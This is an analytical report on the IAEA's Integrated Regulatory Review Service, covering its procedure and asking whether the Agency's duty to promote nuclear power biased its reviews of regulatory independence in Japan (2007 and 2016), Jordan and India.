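The host takes part in nearly every step of an IRRS mission, in keeping with the IAEA's description of it as "neither an inspection nor an audit". The current rules are in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), which replaced a 2013 edition. The IAEA's *IRRS home* page summarises the procedure.

| Step | Usual timing | Who is in charge |
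|---|---|---|
| Formal request | Two to three years before the mission | The government |
| Self-assessment | More than nine months' work | The regulator, with other national bodies |
| Preparatory meeting | Six to nine months before | The host, the team leader and an IAEA coordinator |
| Background documents | Two months before | The host |
| Mission | Nine to 15 days | The review team |
| Comments on the draft report | A few weeks after | The host |
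| Final report | Within two months of the comments | The team leader and the coordinator |
| Follow-up mission | Two to four years later | The government, which must request it |

The government sends its request to the head of the safety department, so the Department of Nuclear Energy has no formal part in accepting it. The Agency can also recommend that a state request a mission, and may send a draft proposal. In principle, a promoter could use this to arrange a review at a convenient time for a reactor project, though this would be risky because the report might be unfavourable.

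An EU directive requires member states to undergo a peer review every ten years, so the IAEA has less need to persuade their governments to accept a visit. In *The key role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service*, two IAEA officials told NucNet that IRRS had become these countries' "preferred choice". That preference could change, so the Agency still has some reason to keep its hosts content.

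Countries planning their first reactor can ask for a different mission, the Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review, which examines the whole national programme. All parts of the Agency take part, and an official stressed to Nuclear Engineering International that it is "not a regulatory review". The distinction is useful because it keeps the department that helps countries build reactors out of the formal judgement on their regulators.

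A full-scope IRRS mission consists of ten modules and discussions of policy. The first four modules cover the national framework, including the regulator's independence. The next five cover the regulator's main tasks of licensing, assessing safety, inspecting, and writing and enforcing rules. The tenth covers emergencies. Two further modules, on nuclear security and on countries starting a nuclear programme, are optional.

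A government that wants to exclude an agency, a facility or an activity should justify the request, and the mission then counts as limited in scope. This gives independence some protection as a review topic, because a minister who would rather not discuss it cannot drop the relevant modules and still claim to have hosted a full review. The protection is weaker when the government excludes a single ministry or laboratory. The IAEA asks for a justification, but its account of the procedure does not describe any power to reject a poor one.

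The Agency has also introduced focused-scope missions for countries that have completed two full cycles, each with a first mission and a follow-up, on the reasoning that a third full review would find little in areas where nothing significant has changed. This saves effort and suits most technical subjects, but it suits independence less well. A new law that puts the regulator under a minister would count as a significant change and should bring independence back into scope, but a focused mission could easily miss private pressure from the same minister because it involves no formal change.

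Before the mission, the host country assesses itself. The regulator and other national bodies answer the Agency's questionnaires, attach supporting documents, compare their answers with the safety standards and draw up a plan to fix any shortcomings. In Thailand, the regulator, the Office of Atoms for Peace, first met Agency staff to discuss the scope and learn about the self-assessment. The answers influence what reviewers ask later. The host's own government could introduce promotional pressure at this stage, since an official who depends on the energy ministry may not want to write that the ministry interferes. The Agency's staff have less influence over the answers. Reviewers check the answers during the mission, but it is harder for them to check a subject the host left out than one it misreported.

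The preparatory meeting settles the terms of reference. The host also chooses topics for the policy discussions, and the Agency may propose others. Because these discussions are for exchanging experience, a government could offer to discuss its regulator's independence there in the hope of avoiding formal criticism. In a full-scope mission, the team would still have to compare the arrangements with the standards, so the tactic should fail if the reviewers are alert to it.

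### The reviewers and their evidence

A review team usually has 12 to 21 members, most of them officials who regulate nuclear safety in their own countries. The leader is a senior regulator who has reviewed other countries. At least half of the other reviewers should have taken part in an earlier mission, as reviewers or hosts. The Agency adds a few of its own staff.

One of them, the coordinator, has more influence than the title suggests. The coordinator is the host's main contact throughout, helps to settle the scope, recruits the team and receives the host's comments on the report. If senior managers in Vienna wanted a gentle review, they would have to persuade the coordinator, and nobody outside could tell whether the team had been picked for that purpose.

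The one explicit safeguard in choosing reviewers is that the coordinator consults the host about the team, "to avoid any conflict of interests". That should exclude someone who has worked for the host's regulator, for instance. But it does not address the Agency's own interest in promoting nuclear power, and it gives the government under review a say in who conducts the review. A better protection is that the outside reviewers work for regulators at home, so Grossi cannot promote or dismiss them, and a report that missed an obvious fault could embarrass them among their colleagues.

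Serving regulators have a different reason to be lenient, however. They both conduct and host reviews, so someone who writes a harsh report one year may receive a team from that country in another. This would happen in any organisation that used peer review, whether or not it had a duty to promote. If an IRRS report is lenient about a regulator's independence, professional courtesy could therefore explain it just as well as the IAEA's promotional mandate.

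The day before the mission opens, the team meets and the coordinator briefs the reviewers on the host's "national issues, sensitive areas, priorities" and other matters. A briefing on sensitive areas could help the reviewers ask hard questions competently, or it could discourage them from raising those subjects. The briefing is private, so only those present know which effect it had.

During the mission the reviewers read documents, interview the regulator's staff and other officials, and watch the regulator at work in its offices and at the facilities it oversees. These methods are good at showing whether inspectors know their job, but less good at detecting pressure on them or their colleagues. Inspectors tend to be careful when foreign visitors are watching, and an official pressured by a minister may not say so in an interview that the regulator arranged. The Agency's summary of the methods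 does not mention interviews with local residents, campaigners or former staff, who would have less to lose by being frank. A team could seek them out, but it would have to fit the interviews into a schedule of about two weeks that also covers hospitals, waste and emergency planning.

### Standards, grades and drafts

The reviewers then compare what they have learned with the IAEA's safety standards, chiefly GSR Part 1. All member states, including those that sell reactors and those that oppose nuclear power, may attend the committees that draft these standards. This range of opinion provides some protection against standards written to suit vendors, but it also encourages wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

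Vague wording leaves more to the team's judgement. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Guidelines* (2013, since replaced) promised an "objective comparison" with the standards, but also acknowledged that countries organise regulation differently and that there is "no absolute measure" of whether a system is adequate. Both statements are reasonable, but together they allow one team to treat a regulator's place inside a ministry as a national custom and another to treat it as a shortfall.

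A review team must base a recommendation on the Safety Requirements and a suggestion on the Safety Guides, which describe good ways of meeting those requirements. Because the Requirements include independence, a team that finds a real lack of it should issue a recommendation. This rule is the main obstacle to downgrading a criticism to be tactful, but it works only if the team first agrees that the regulator falls short. The 2007 mission to Japan did not reach that conclusion, so it could make a suggestion without breaking the rule.

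Review teams can give two levels of praise. A "good practice" must be outstanding and better than what reviewers generally see elsewhere. The Agency has a written policy on when a team may use the term, presumably because teams had used it too freely. Teams can record something notable that doesn't meet that standard as a "good performance". Criticism has no equivalent lower grade that is as easy to meet, so a team that wants to include praise can usually find something to praise.

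During the mission, the host comments on a preliminary version of the report, mainly to correct facts, and it receives the final draft at the closing meeting. It can send further corrections in the following weeks, but the Agency notes that "usually findings are not changed at this stage". Any bargaining over a finding is therefore likely to happen during the mission. Readers of the published report cannot tell whether a suggestion began as a recommendation.

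The main host is usually the regulator, which may not want a softer text. A regulator short of money or freedom may be glad to have foreign reviewers tell its government so. Some regulators value the scrutiny. The IAEA reported that André-Claude Lacoste, then chairman of France's regulator, called it "very valuable" to have twenty experts screen the organisation for two weeks. The energy ministry may feel differently about a finding that the regulator lacks money or freedom. What the team hears in the closing days could depend on whether the regulator or the ministry has more influence, and a regulator that lacks independence is least able to argue for a report that says so.

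### Publication, follow-up and mission totals

The Agency sends the final report to the government, which decides whether to publish it. The Agency encourages publication but does not require it. Promotion could influence this decision, since a government anxious to reassure voters or lenders could withhold an unfavourable report, with little to deter it except the awkwardness of explaining the refusal.

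The published reports are online, but the Agency's IRRS page gives a total only for missions (149 between 2006 and 2024), which is a poor guide to how many reports the public can read. If governments mostly withhold the severe reports, the published ones will make IRRS teams look more lenient than they are and will mislead anyone who uses them to test the Agency for bias.

Between July 2024 and June 2025 the Agency began six missions, to South Korea, Bulgaria, Ghana, Thailand, China and its own internal regulator. It also carried out follow-ups in Latvia and Spain. The Thailand and China missions, the only ones counted here for 2025, bring the total to at least 151.

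The IAEA's regular budget supports the staff who run the review programme, and the European Union has helped to pay for missions to its member states under a series of agreements since 2011. EU funds also contributed to reviewer training, a revision of the guidelines and a shorter self-assessment questionnaire. A group of governments that host reviews has therefore helped to fund changes in how reviews work. This is relevant to judging the system's independence from its hosts, though it is not evidence that reviews are lenient, since the EU's own law requires effective regulators.

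The government has to request the follow-up mission as well, though the Agency encourages states to ask for both missions at the outset. Follow-up missions from 2018 to 2022 examined 669 recommendations and suggestions and closed just under 85 per cent of them. The rate for individual countries ranged from 50 to 98 per cent.

A little over 100 findings remained open. The IAEA reports that most of them concerned a few subjects, including passing nuclear laws and giving regulators enough money and staff. A regulator cannot do these things for itself, and its independence, both in law and in practice, depends largely on them. A country could close nearly all its findings by rewriting procedures and still leave its regulator reliant on a reluctant ministry. Still, the follow-up teams left these findings open, which shows that they do not simply accept promises, at least in these cases.

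### The mission to Jordan in November 2026

A recent mission to Jordan gives an idea of how the Agency presents its findings to the public. Jordan has a research reactor and large uranium resources, and is considering small modular reactors to generate its first nuclear power. A negative review of its regulator, the Energy and Minerals Regulatory Commission, could therefore be inconvenient for an agency that promotes nuclear power. Ramzi Jammal, a senior official of Canada's regulator, led the team of 12 experts from 12 countries and three IAEA staff members.

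The mission appears to have been a full IRRS, because the subjects listed in World Nuclear News' *IAEA reviews Jordan's nuclear regulatory framework* (2026) match all ten core modules, from the responsibilities of government to emergency planning. However, the article does not use the term "full scope", and a mission can cover every module and still leave out a particular facility or agency.

The public summary is favourable. The team found a "well-established regulatory framework" and listed seven good performances, including innovative outreach to children about radiation safety. Another was Jordan's commitment to international peer review, which in effect praised Jordan for inviting the team. The team also listed four areas for "further enhancement", saying Jordan should develop its management system, make its core regulatory functions more consistent and effective, strengthen certain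 safety requirements, and modernise its record-keeping.

The second finding could be serious because the core functions include licensing, inspection and enforcement. Performing these inconsistently is a much more serious problem than having old filing cabinets, but the summary gives both the same weight. It also does not separate recommendations from suggestions, so a reader cannot tell how serious any of the four findings is.

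The only mention of independence comes from the commission's chairman, who said that the mission reflected Jordan's commitment to an "independent and effective" system. The team neither confirmed nor disputed this in its reported remarks. It may have found nothing wrong, or the full report may contain a recommendation that the summary covers under a broader heading. The government will receive that report about three months after the mission, and until then the public has only the favourable summary.

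This tone is probably too common to prove that the Agency was promoting nuclear power. When an IRRS team examined the Agency's internal regulator for radiation safety in 2024, the Director General's report also described that system as "well established" and praised its dedication to improvement, although no reactor sale depended on the result. Such phrases seem to be standard courtesy in peer reviews, and readers can learn very little from them about whether a regulator is independent of the people it regulates. World Nuclear News belongs to the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, so the industry also had some say in what was reported from the mission.

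## The 2007 review of Japan's nuclear regulator

In June 2007 an IAEA team judged that Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was independent of the officials who promoted nuclear power. NISA oversaw Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down less than four years later. A parliamentary commission later found that NISA had been a captured regulator. The IAEA team's judgment now looks mistaken, but it is much harder to show that the IAEA's duty to promote nuclear power caused the mistake.

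### A regulator inside an energy ministry

Japan had combined promotion and regulation long before it created NISA. From 1978 the trade and industry minister, whose ministry developed nuclear power, also licensed commercial reactors. In 1999 an accident at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* attributes the accident partly to another government body, the Science and Technology Agency, which had failed to assess the plant's hazards or inspect it effectively. NISA began work in January 2001 as part of a wider government reform. It had about 260 staff, some 90 of whom came from the Science and Technology Agency.

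The reform left nuclear regulation within the ministry that promoted nuclear power. NISA was part of the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (ANRE), which planned the national energy supply. ANRE was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), whose minister both signed reactor licences and ran nuclear energy policy. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office checked NISA's licensing reviews, and the minister had to consider its opinion.

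### Six days in June

André-Claude Lacoste, the head of France's regulator, led the IAEA team that worked in Japan from 25 to 30 June 2007. The team consisted of ten experts from nine countries and two IAEA staff who coordinated the mission. Japan limited the scope to nuclear power plants and left out radiation protection, but at a preparatory meeting in February, the Japanese side had proposed the regulator's "effective independence" as a topic for discussion.

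The IAEA report addresses the question in one paragraph. The reviewers noted that METI and ANRE both promoted nuclear energy. They added that the law required the minister to put safety ahead of promotion if the two conflicted, and that METI had based its strategic plan on this priority. They concluded that NISA was "effectively independent from ANRE", as the IAEA's standard required, and suggested only that the law could show this more clearly in future.

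This conclusion covers ANRE but not METI or its minister, although the reviewers had just named the ministry as a promoter. The evidence for it is also thin. Before the mission, the IAEA had rightly asked NISA for specific examples of its dealings with METI and ANRE, but the chapter cites no examples, such as an occasion when NISA had refused something the ministry wanted. It relies on the minister's legal duties as proof that NISA was independent in practice.

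According to a later chapter, many of NISA's officials had joined METI straight from university and expected to work in several of its departments during their careers. They usually stayed at NISA for about three years. Officials who would soon need a job elsewhere in the ministry had a reason not to offend colleagues who promoted nuclear power. This should have worried the reviewers more, but they discussed the rotation only as a threat to NISA's expertise and suggested that the agency consider different patterns.

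The reviewers were concerned that NISA might be too domineering towards the industry. They had the impression that it tended to "direct and overrule operating organizations, rather than listening to them". As a priority, they suggested that NISA continue to foster relations with industry that were "frank and open, yet formal and based on mutual understanding and respect". They also suggested more "trust building" between its staff and the companies. They praised NISA's programme for managing these relationships, which included meetings between its head and the presidents of the power companies, as reflecting "best practice".

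This advice looks bad after Fukushima. But its wording about frankness, formality and respect comes almost directly from GS-R-1, the IAEA's standard of 2000, so it is weak evidence of what this team wanted. The advice is also sensible for a regulator that is domineering, so if the reviewers made an error, it was in judging that Japan's regulator was.

Acting on other findings would have made NISA stronger. The law allowed inspections only at set times, and inspectors depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the company for some of their access. The reviewers recommended that inspectors have the authority to inspect, interview people and demand documents at any time. They also recommended that NISA clarify its authority to shut down a badly run plant and take the main responsibility for developing safety regulations. A team determined to protect the industry would probably not have made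 these recommendations.

### The Diet commission and the evidence of capture

In 2012 a commission of Japan's parliament, the Diet, reached a much harsher conclusion. It found that the relationship between NISA and Tepco, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, amounted to "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

The commission had far more information than the IAEA team. Its members included a former chief prosecutor and the head of a business association in Okuma, in Fukushima Prefecture (National Diet of Japan, 2012). It held 900 hours of hearings, made nine trips to nuclear plants, and surveyed displaced residents and workers from Fukushima Daiichi. It also did its work after the accident, which made earlier lapses easier to find and perhaps easier to condemn.

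The commission called Japan's nuclear law a "patchwork", and its rules "outdated relative to those of other countries and, in some cases, obsolete". These remarks appear in the second technical volume of the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), which also provides a good deal of evidence about how NISA dealt with the companies:

- In 1992 the Nuclear Safety Commission asked companies to prepare for severe accidents but left the measures voluntary. They were still voluntary in 2011.
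- From 2003 companies had to review the safety of each plant every ten years, but they did not have to send NISA the results.
- NISA had no legal basis for ordering improvements to an old plant when the technical standards behind its permit changed. After the earthquake guidelines were revised in 2006, it asked companies to reassess the danger from earthquakes and tsunamis. Tepco had not finished by March 2011.
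- On 7 February 2011, a month before the accident, NISA approved another ten years of operation for the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi.

All this is consistent with either capture or weakness. A regulator that cannot order an improvement will look lenient whether or not it wants to please the industry. In June 2011 NISA's spokesman told The Japan Times that it could not compel Tepco to build adequate defences against a tsunami, although it had followed the Nuclear Safety Commission's guideline. METI had also acted against the company, suspending a licence for a year after employees falsified leak tests at Fukushima Daiichi. Carpenter and Moss would want more evidence than this before accepting the charge of capture. Still, NISA repeatedly let companies decide how quickly to deal with serious risks, and most of the arrangements that allowed this were in place when the IAEA team visited.

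The commission and the IAEA team did not strictly contradict each other, since the team assessed NISA's independence from an energy agency and the commission assessed its independence from a power company. But the IAEA's standard requires independence from both, and the team had worried about the opposite problem in NISA's relations with the companies.

### Did the IAEA call for independence in 2007?

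After the accident, some press reports credited the IAEA with a warning it had not given. An IAEA team visited Japan in May 2011 and advised the government to ensure that "regulatory independence and clarity of roles are preserved in all circumstances". The Japan Times reported this advice in June and added that the IAEA "gave Japan the same advice in 2007".

The newspaper was partly right, because in 2007 the reviewers had recommended that Japan clarify the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, which matches the later advice on clear roles. But the two teams differed on independence. The 2007 team thought NISA was already independent and suggested making this clearer in the law. A minister reading that would have had no reason to move NISA out of METI, and might well have cited the report as a reason to leave it there.

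The report's text shows that the IAEA's reviewers did not identify the lack of separation as a problem. If they had urged separation in 2007 and Japan had ignored them, the episode would show that the IAEA was frank but could not enforce its advice. The difference matters to both sides of the argument over the agency.

### The IAEA's second opinion

The IAEA changed its assessment in its 2015 study of the accident. About 180 experts from 42 countries worked on the study, under the direction of a group of IAEA senior managers. The study quotes the 2007 verdict and then states that, "in retrospect", NISA evidently "lacked the requisite de jure independence" from bodies that promoted nuclear energy, because it was subordinate to a minister who was also responsible for national policy on the use of nuclear energy.

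The phrase "in retrospect" is generous, because the accident revealed nothing new about NISA's place in the government, which the 2007 reviewers had described accurately. The correction is also incomplete. It concerns only de jure independence, meaning independence in law, while the 2007 team had made a claim about practice and admitted that the law could be clearer. One could accept the 2015 sentence and still believe that NISA had been independent in its daily work. The volume reports failings in that work but does not explain how the 2007 team reached its conclusion.

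The IAEA's 2015 volume gives the team more credit on severe accidents. The team had noticed that Japan had no legal requirements for accidents worse than those its plants were designed to withstand, and had suggested that NISA continue developing a systematic approach to them. The IAEA's experts wrote in 2015 that "no effective action was taken". This advice was among the most valuable in the 2007 report, but the team graded it as a suggestion, which is weaker than a recommendation. One passage in the 2015 volume mistakenly calls part of it a recommendation. Nobody can know whether a stronger grade would have led the Japanese government to act.

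Greenpeace's criticism, by Vande Putte and colleagues, came out in May 2015, three months before the technical volumes, so it responded only to the summary report and could not take account of the passage on NISA's legal position. Two of its three parts dealt with the effects of radiation on health and the environment. The part on safety also covered the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which had replaced NISA in September 2012. Greenpeace alleged that the NRA had accepted a violation of its own earthquake rules when it approved the restart of the Sendai reactors, and that the IAEA had no evidence that Japanese regulation was close to the world's highest standard. In Greenpeace's view, the IAEA was repeating its response to Chernobyl, when it admitted past regulatory failures and then assured the public that better standards would make nuclear power safe.

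The Director General, Yukiya Amano, publicly praised Japan's reforms before the IAEA had reviewed the NRA. He wrote in the 2015 report that they "gave regulators clearer responsibilities and greater authority". The IAEA reviewed the NRA the following January, and at the end of the mission the head of its safety department, Juan Carlos Lentijo, said that the new system "provides for clearer responsibilities and greater authority to the regulatory body" (IAEA (2016)). The similarity might mean only that both men were describing the same law, which had indeed changed. But a review team may find it awkward to disagree when the head of the organisation has already praised its hosts in public.

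### The verdict on the new regulator

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) shows that the 2016 mission was more thorough than the one in 2007.

| | NISA, June 2007 | NRA, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of mission | 6 days | 12 days |
| Outside experts | 10, from 9 countries | 19, from 17 countries |
| Scope | Nuclear power plants | Most nuclear facilities and radiation sources, but not medical uses or transport |
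| Regulator's parent ministry | METI, which promoted nuclear power | Ministry of the Environment |
| Who chose its head | Not covered in the finding on independence | The prime minister, with the Diet's consent |
| Local government among the visits | No | Yes, at Takahama |

The team found that the NRA had shown "effective (de facto) independence". It based this on the NRA's openness and some of its regulatory actions, and limited the finding to "those aspects". The report also says that, after a series of safety violations at the Monju experimental reactor, the NRA recommended that the responsible ministry find another operator. That recommendation must have been unwelcome to a promoter of nuclear power, and the 2007 report lacked this kind of evidence of independence.

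Lentijo's colleagues were less careful in public. In the press release, the only version most people will have read, the team leader, Philippe Jamet, said that the NRA "has demonstrated its independence and transparency" and left out the qualification.

The 2016 report also describes a "no-return rule", which forbids NRA staff to transfer to government bodies that promote nuclear energy. The rule addresses the career problem that the 2007 team had treated as a matter of expertise, but the law allowed a five-year transition, so the rule had not taken full effect when the reviewers praised the new arrangements. They also asked Japan to change the law so that the NRA could inspect plants more effectively, which was much the same advice Japan had received in 2007.

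Outsiders have been more critical of the NRA than the reviewers were. The reviewers wrote that it had applied its new rules strictly when considering restarts. Greenpeace alleged the opposite about Sendai, which is not on the reviewers' published list of visits. The International House of Japan (2026) questions the popular belief that the accident destroyed the "safety myth", the old assurance that Japanese plants were safe, and that the new regulations are therefore strict. These doubts do not refute the finding on independence, because a regulator can be independent of promoters and still set rules that are too weak. That finding also rests on much better evidence than the one in 2007.

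The favourable verdict is weak evidence for or against bias. Japan had restarted two reactors in 2015 and was considering others, so an organisation that promotes nuclear power would have welcomed the verdict. But a neutral reviewer would probably also have approved of a regulator that was no longer part of METI.

### Why the reviewers passed NISA

The 2007 verdict is more informative, because one might have expected a neutral reviewer to reach a different one. The simplest explanation is that formal arrangements could easily satisfy the standard. GS-R-1 required a regulator to be "effectively independent" of promoters but did not specify what evidence would show it. The reviewers more or less accepted a separate agency with its own duties and a law that put safety first as sufficient evidence. But the same wording could also have supported a finding that no agency inside METI was effectively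 independent of ANRE.

Lack of time made it harder for the reviewers to look beyond the formal arrangements. Their six days included the closing meeting as well as writing and discussing the report, and they had to give NISA a draft by midday on the fifth day. The programme set aside one session of two and a half hours for the relationships between NISA, ANRE and METI. The interview with ANRE took place on the fourth day. Ian Grant of Canada and Charles-Antoine Louet of France, who were responsible for the chapter on government, were due to spend that day at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, so colleagues presumably did the interview for them.

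The team also heard from few people with a reason to complain. While preparing in February, its members said they needed "sufficient contact with reality" and proposed meeting local governments and non-governmental organisations as well as officials and companies. They then agreed the list with NISA. The final list of visits includes ANRE, the power companies' federation and an industry institute, but no local government or campaign group. The report does not explain who dropped these groups or why.

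The host's influence may have mattered in this case, mainly because Japan had not requested a follow-up mission by the time of the accident, nearly four years after the review. Its control of the scope matters less, because the scope included independence. A second team could have asked what had happened to the suggestions on legislation and severe accidents, but it would not necessarily have reopened the favourable verdict on independence.

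Courtesy among regulators is another plausible explanation. Lacoste's agency had hosted the first full IRRS mission in 2006, a year before he led the one to Japan. The heads of Japan's regulatory bodies had met their counterparts from eight other countries every year since 1997, and six of those countries supplied reviewers in 2007. Kunihisa Soda, who represented the Nuclear Safety Commission during the mission, had presided over the 2005 meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety at which states discussed the idea of IRRS.

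Telling a colleague that his agency lacks independence would be uncomfortable in such a small circle, but it is less clear that courtesy changed this verdict. The same reviewers told NISA that its inspectors lacked basic powers, which was also uncomfortable to hear. But acting on that advice would have given NISA more power, whereas a finding that it was not independent would have reflected badly on its past decisions and on the ministry above it.

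### Where the duty to promote might come in

None of these explanations requires a promotional mandate. Nearly all the outside reviewers worked for nuclear safety authorities, and promoting nuclear power was not part of their job. One came from Germany, which had already passed a law to phase out its reactors. If the IAEA's duty to promote nuclear power affected the verdict, it must have done so through the IAEA's staff, the standard used in the review or the choice of reviewers.

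The staff had opportunities to influence the report. Gustavo Caruso, the coordinator, and his deputy prepared the mission and took part in it, and Jamet, then an IAEA director, gave the closing remarks. (Caruso also coordinated the 2016 mission, which Jamet led after moving to the French regulator.) However, all three worked on nuclear safety, and having these opportunities is not evidence that they used them. The IAEA also had a reason unrelated to reactor sales to keep Japan satisfied, because Japan was a major source of money and staff for its nuclear safety programme in Asia. An organisation that only reviewed regulators might have had the same reason to keep a major contributor satisfied.

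To show bias through the staff, critics would need correspondence showing that Caruso or a manager in Vienna had pressed the reviewers to soften the finding, preferably for a reason connected to nuclear power's prospects. To show bias in the standard, they would need records of the negotiations over GS-R-1 showing that promoters resisted a stricter test of independence and that the IAEA's staff sided with them. The vagueness of "effectively independent" is not enough by itself. To show bias in the choice of team, critics would need to know which experts the IAEA had considered and rejected. It would be strong evidence if those rejected had criticised regulators inside energy ministries.

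The most useful documents would probably be the draft that the team gave NISA on Friday 29 June and any earlier versions. NISA had that afternoon to consider the draft, and the two sides discussed it that evening and the next day. If Grant and Louet first recommended separating NISA from METI, and an IAEA official turned this into a suggestion about the wording of the law, the critics would have a strong case. If the change followed NISA's comments, the host's influence would be the better explanation. If the first draft already contained the verdict, then most likely the reviewers, though experienced regulators, spent a few days looking at an agency inside METI and accepted what they were told.

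## What other reviews run by or at the IAEA have said about independence

In 2015 an IRRS team visited India and found that, much as in Japan, the nuclear regulator answered to a body that also governed the nuclear industry. This time the reviewers recommended a change in the law. So IAEA teams do sometimes report a lack of independence, even in a country that plans many new reactors. But the Indian government had already said it wanted this change, and seven years later it still had not made it.

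Counting the IRRS reports that criticise a regulator's independence would give a broader picture than a few cases, but the total would be hard to interpret. In its report on India, the IAEA warns that the number of findings is "in no way a measure of the status of the regulatory body" and that readers should not compare it between countries. Interpreting the total would also require a separate estimate of how many regulators lacked independence. Thirty critical reports in 100 would suggest accurate reviewing if 30 of the regulators had the problem, but very lenient reviewing if 80 did.

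### India's regulator in 2015

India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB), set up in 1983, reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, the country's highest nuclear energy policy body. The commission also oversaw the industry, through the Department of Atomic Energy and the state company that runs most of the reactors. It approved the regulator's budget and heard appeals against the regulator's decisions. Opponents could also go to court. They did so over the Kudankulam plant, and the judges upheld the regulator.

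The review team had 11 outside experts from nine countries and stayed for 12 days, twice as long as the team in Japan in 2007. It met the chairman of the commission, who said the commission did not interfere in regulatory decisions. The head of the state company agreed, and gave evidence that the company put safety before commercial considerations.

This was weak evidence, because neither official was likely to admit interference to foreign visitors, and a company's own caution does not show that its regulator could overrule it. The reviewers wrote only that they "did not notice instances" of compromised independence in practice, which is careful wording because two weeks of interviews with senior officials would seldom reveal any.

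Because the industry and the regulator both reported to the commission, the team saw no clear separation between the two, and saw a "potential to compromise the independence" of the regulator. It didn't need to prove interference to recommend that the government "embed in law, the AERB as an independent regulatory body", separate from any organisation that could unduly influence its decisions.

| | Japan, 2007 | India, 2015 |
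|---|---|---|
| Body above the regulator | A ministry that promoted nuclear power | A commission that also governed the industry |
| Team's view of practice | "Effectively independent" of the energy agency | No compromised decision noticed |
| Finding on the law | Suggestion to show independence more clearly | Recommendation to make the regulator independent |
| What the government did | Left the regulator in the ministry until after the 2011 accident | Gave the regulator statutory recognition in December 2025 |

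The two teams saw similar facts and graded them differently. The newer standard, GSR Part 1, required functional separation, so a team could now find a shortfall from an organisation chart. The Fukushima accident had also shown what a regulator could overlook when it was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the team sent to India had instructions to pay special attention to the accident's lessons.

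Indian politics made the recommendation easier to write. In September 2011 the government had introduced a bill to create a separate regulator, but Parliament had not passed it before an election, so it needed to be reintroduced. The national auditor and a parliamentary committee had both commented on the need to make the regulator legally independent. The reviewers knew this and were in effect supporting a position the government had already taken in an Indian debate. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the IAEA will tell a government something it does not want to hear.

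Still, the team could easily have been gentler by welcoming the pending bill and making a suggestion, as the team in Japan had done. Instead, it chose the stronger grade and listed the finding among the most important in its summary, and the IAEA repeated the finding in a press release.

The team also recommended that the regulator review its own arrangements to make sure it stayed independent in its daily work. This seems somewhat inconsistent with the statement that nobody had noticed a problem there. The reviewers may have had doubts they could not support with an example, or may have thought the safeguards were weak.

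### The follow-up in 2022

India requested a follow-up mission in September 2019, but the pandemic delayed it until June 2022. Ramzi Jammal, who had led the first team, also led this one. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Report to India* (2022) describes little progress on the law. The government proposed a new bill in 2016, had a committee re-examine it in 2017, and then withdrew it. In 2020 another committee began work on amending the existing Atomic Energy Act to establish the regulator instead.

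Officials satisfied the team that this proposal existed, but the reviewers could not study it in detail and left the recommendation open. They also worried about appeals to the Atomic Energy Commission and about the help the Department of Atomic Energy gave the regulator with its budget, accounts and parliamentary work. They could not confirm the scope of these appeals. A committee was considering an arrangement to protect the regulator from interference by the department. Its chair was the secretary of the Atomic Energy Commission, the body above the regulator.

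The same team was more trusting on some other subjects. In 2015 the first team had recommended that the government publish a national safety policy. The policy was still unpublished in 2022, and the drafts had been waiting for the government's approval since the previous August, but the reviewers closed the recommendation because they expected an "imminent signature". They treated the national strategy for radioactive waste the same way. But they refused to accept a plan in place of a law on the regulator's legal status, partly because many more steps remained. If the IAEA's promotional duty had made the team lenient about independence in particular, one would expect it to have been more trusting about the regulator's legal status than about the other subjects.

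The team was more satisfied with the regulator's independence in practice. It closed the 2015 recommendation on that subject after the regulator created a directorate for inspections, inspected plants more often and required outside experts to declare conflicts of interest. It also credited the regulator's agreement with the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which supplies it with technical experts. Under the agreement, an expert cannot advise the regulator and a company it licenses at the same time. These measures help protect the regulator from industry influence, but they do little about pressure from the commission above it.

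The follow-up report also gives the open finding much less prominence than the first report did. Its executive summary states that the team closed 11 of the 13 recommendations and 20 of the 21 suggestions, but does not name the ones left open. A table in the body of the report labels the recommendation on legal independence a "suggestion". This is probably a slip, since the surrounding text calls it a recommendation.

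The press release was even more positive. In it, the IAEA quoted the opinion that the regulator "has acted on all of the recommendations and suggestions" of 2015. But a regulator can act on a recommendation without fulfilling it, and this one was addressed to the government, because a regulator cannot pass a law. Someone who read only the press release and the summary could easily have concluded that India had dealt with the problem. The Indian case therefore offers some support for the worry that promotion affects how the IAEA presents its findings, though politeness may explain the presentation better. It offers rather less support for the claim that promotion changes the verdicts.

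### The law of December 2025

India's Parliament acted in December 2025, more than ten years after the recommendation. The Press Information Bureau's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI)* (2025), a government note on the bill, lists "statutory recognition" of the regulator among its main features. The bill also gives private companies limited access to the nuclear sector and supports a target of 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047. India had about 6.8 gigawatts at the time of the follow-up mission.

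Accounts differ on when the law took effect. *SHANTI Act*, a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, gives 21 December 2025. Nuclear Engineering International's *India passes SHANTI nuclear bill* reported that the law would take effect only once the government announced a date in the official gazette. World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* reported that the government was still consulting on the detailed rules in 2026.

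Statutory recognition meets only part of the 2015 team's recommendation, which was that the regulator be recognised in law and also be separate from bodies that could influence it. Whether it is separate depends on who appoints its members, who controls its money and who hears appeals. In Deccan Herald's *SHANTI Bill new nuke law shields suppliers from disaster liability*, a critic argued that a law devoted to "empowering and insulating the regulator" would have been a much better option. The criticism has some merit, because a single act now covers both the expansion of nuclear power and the body that has to restrain it, as the 1962 act did. But guarantees of independence can be strong or weak under either kind of act.

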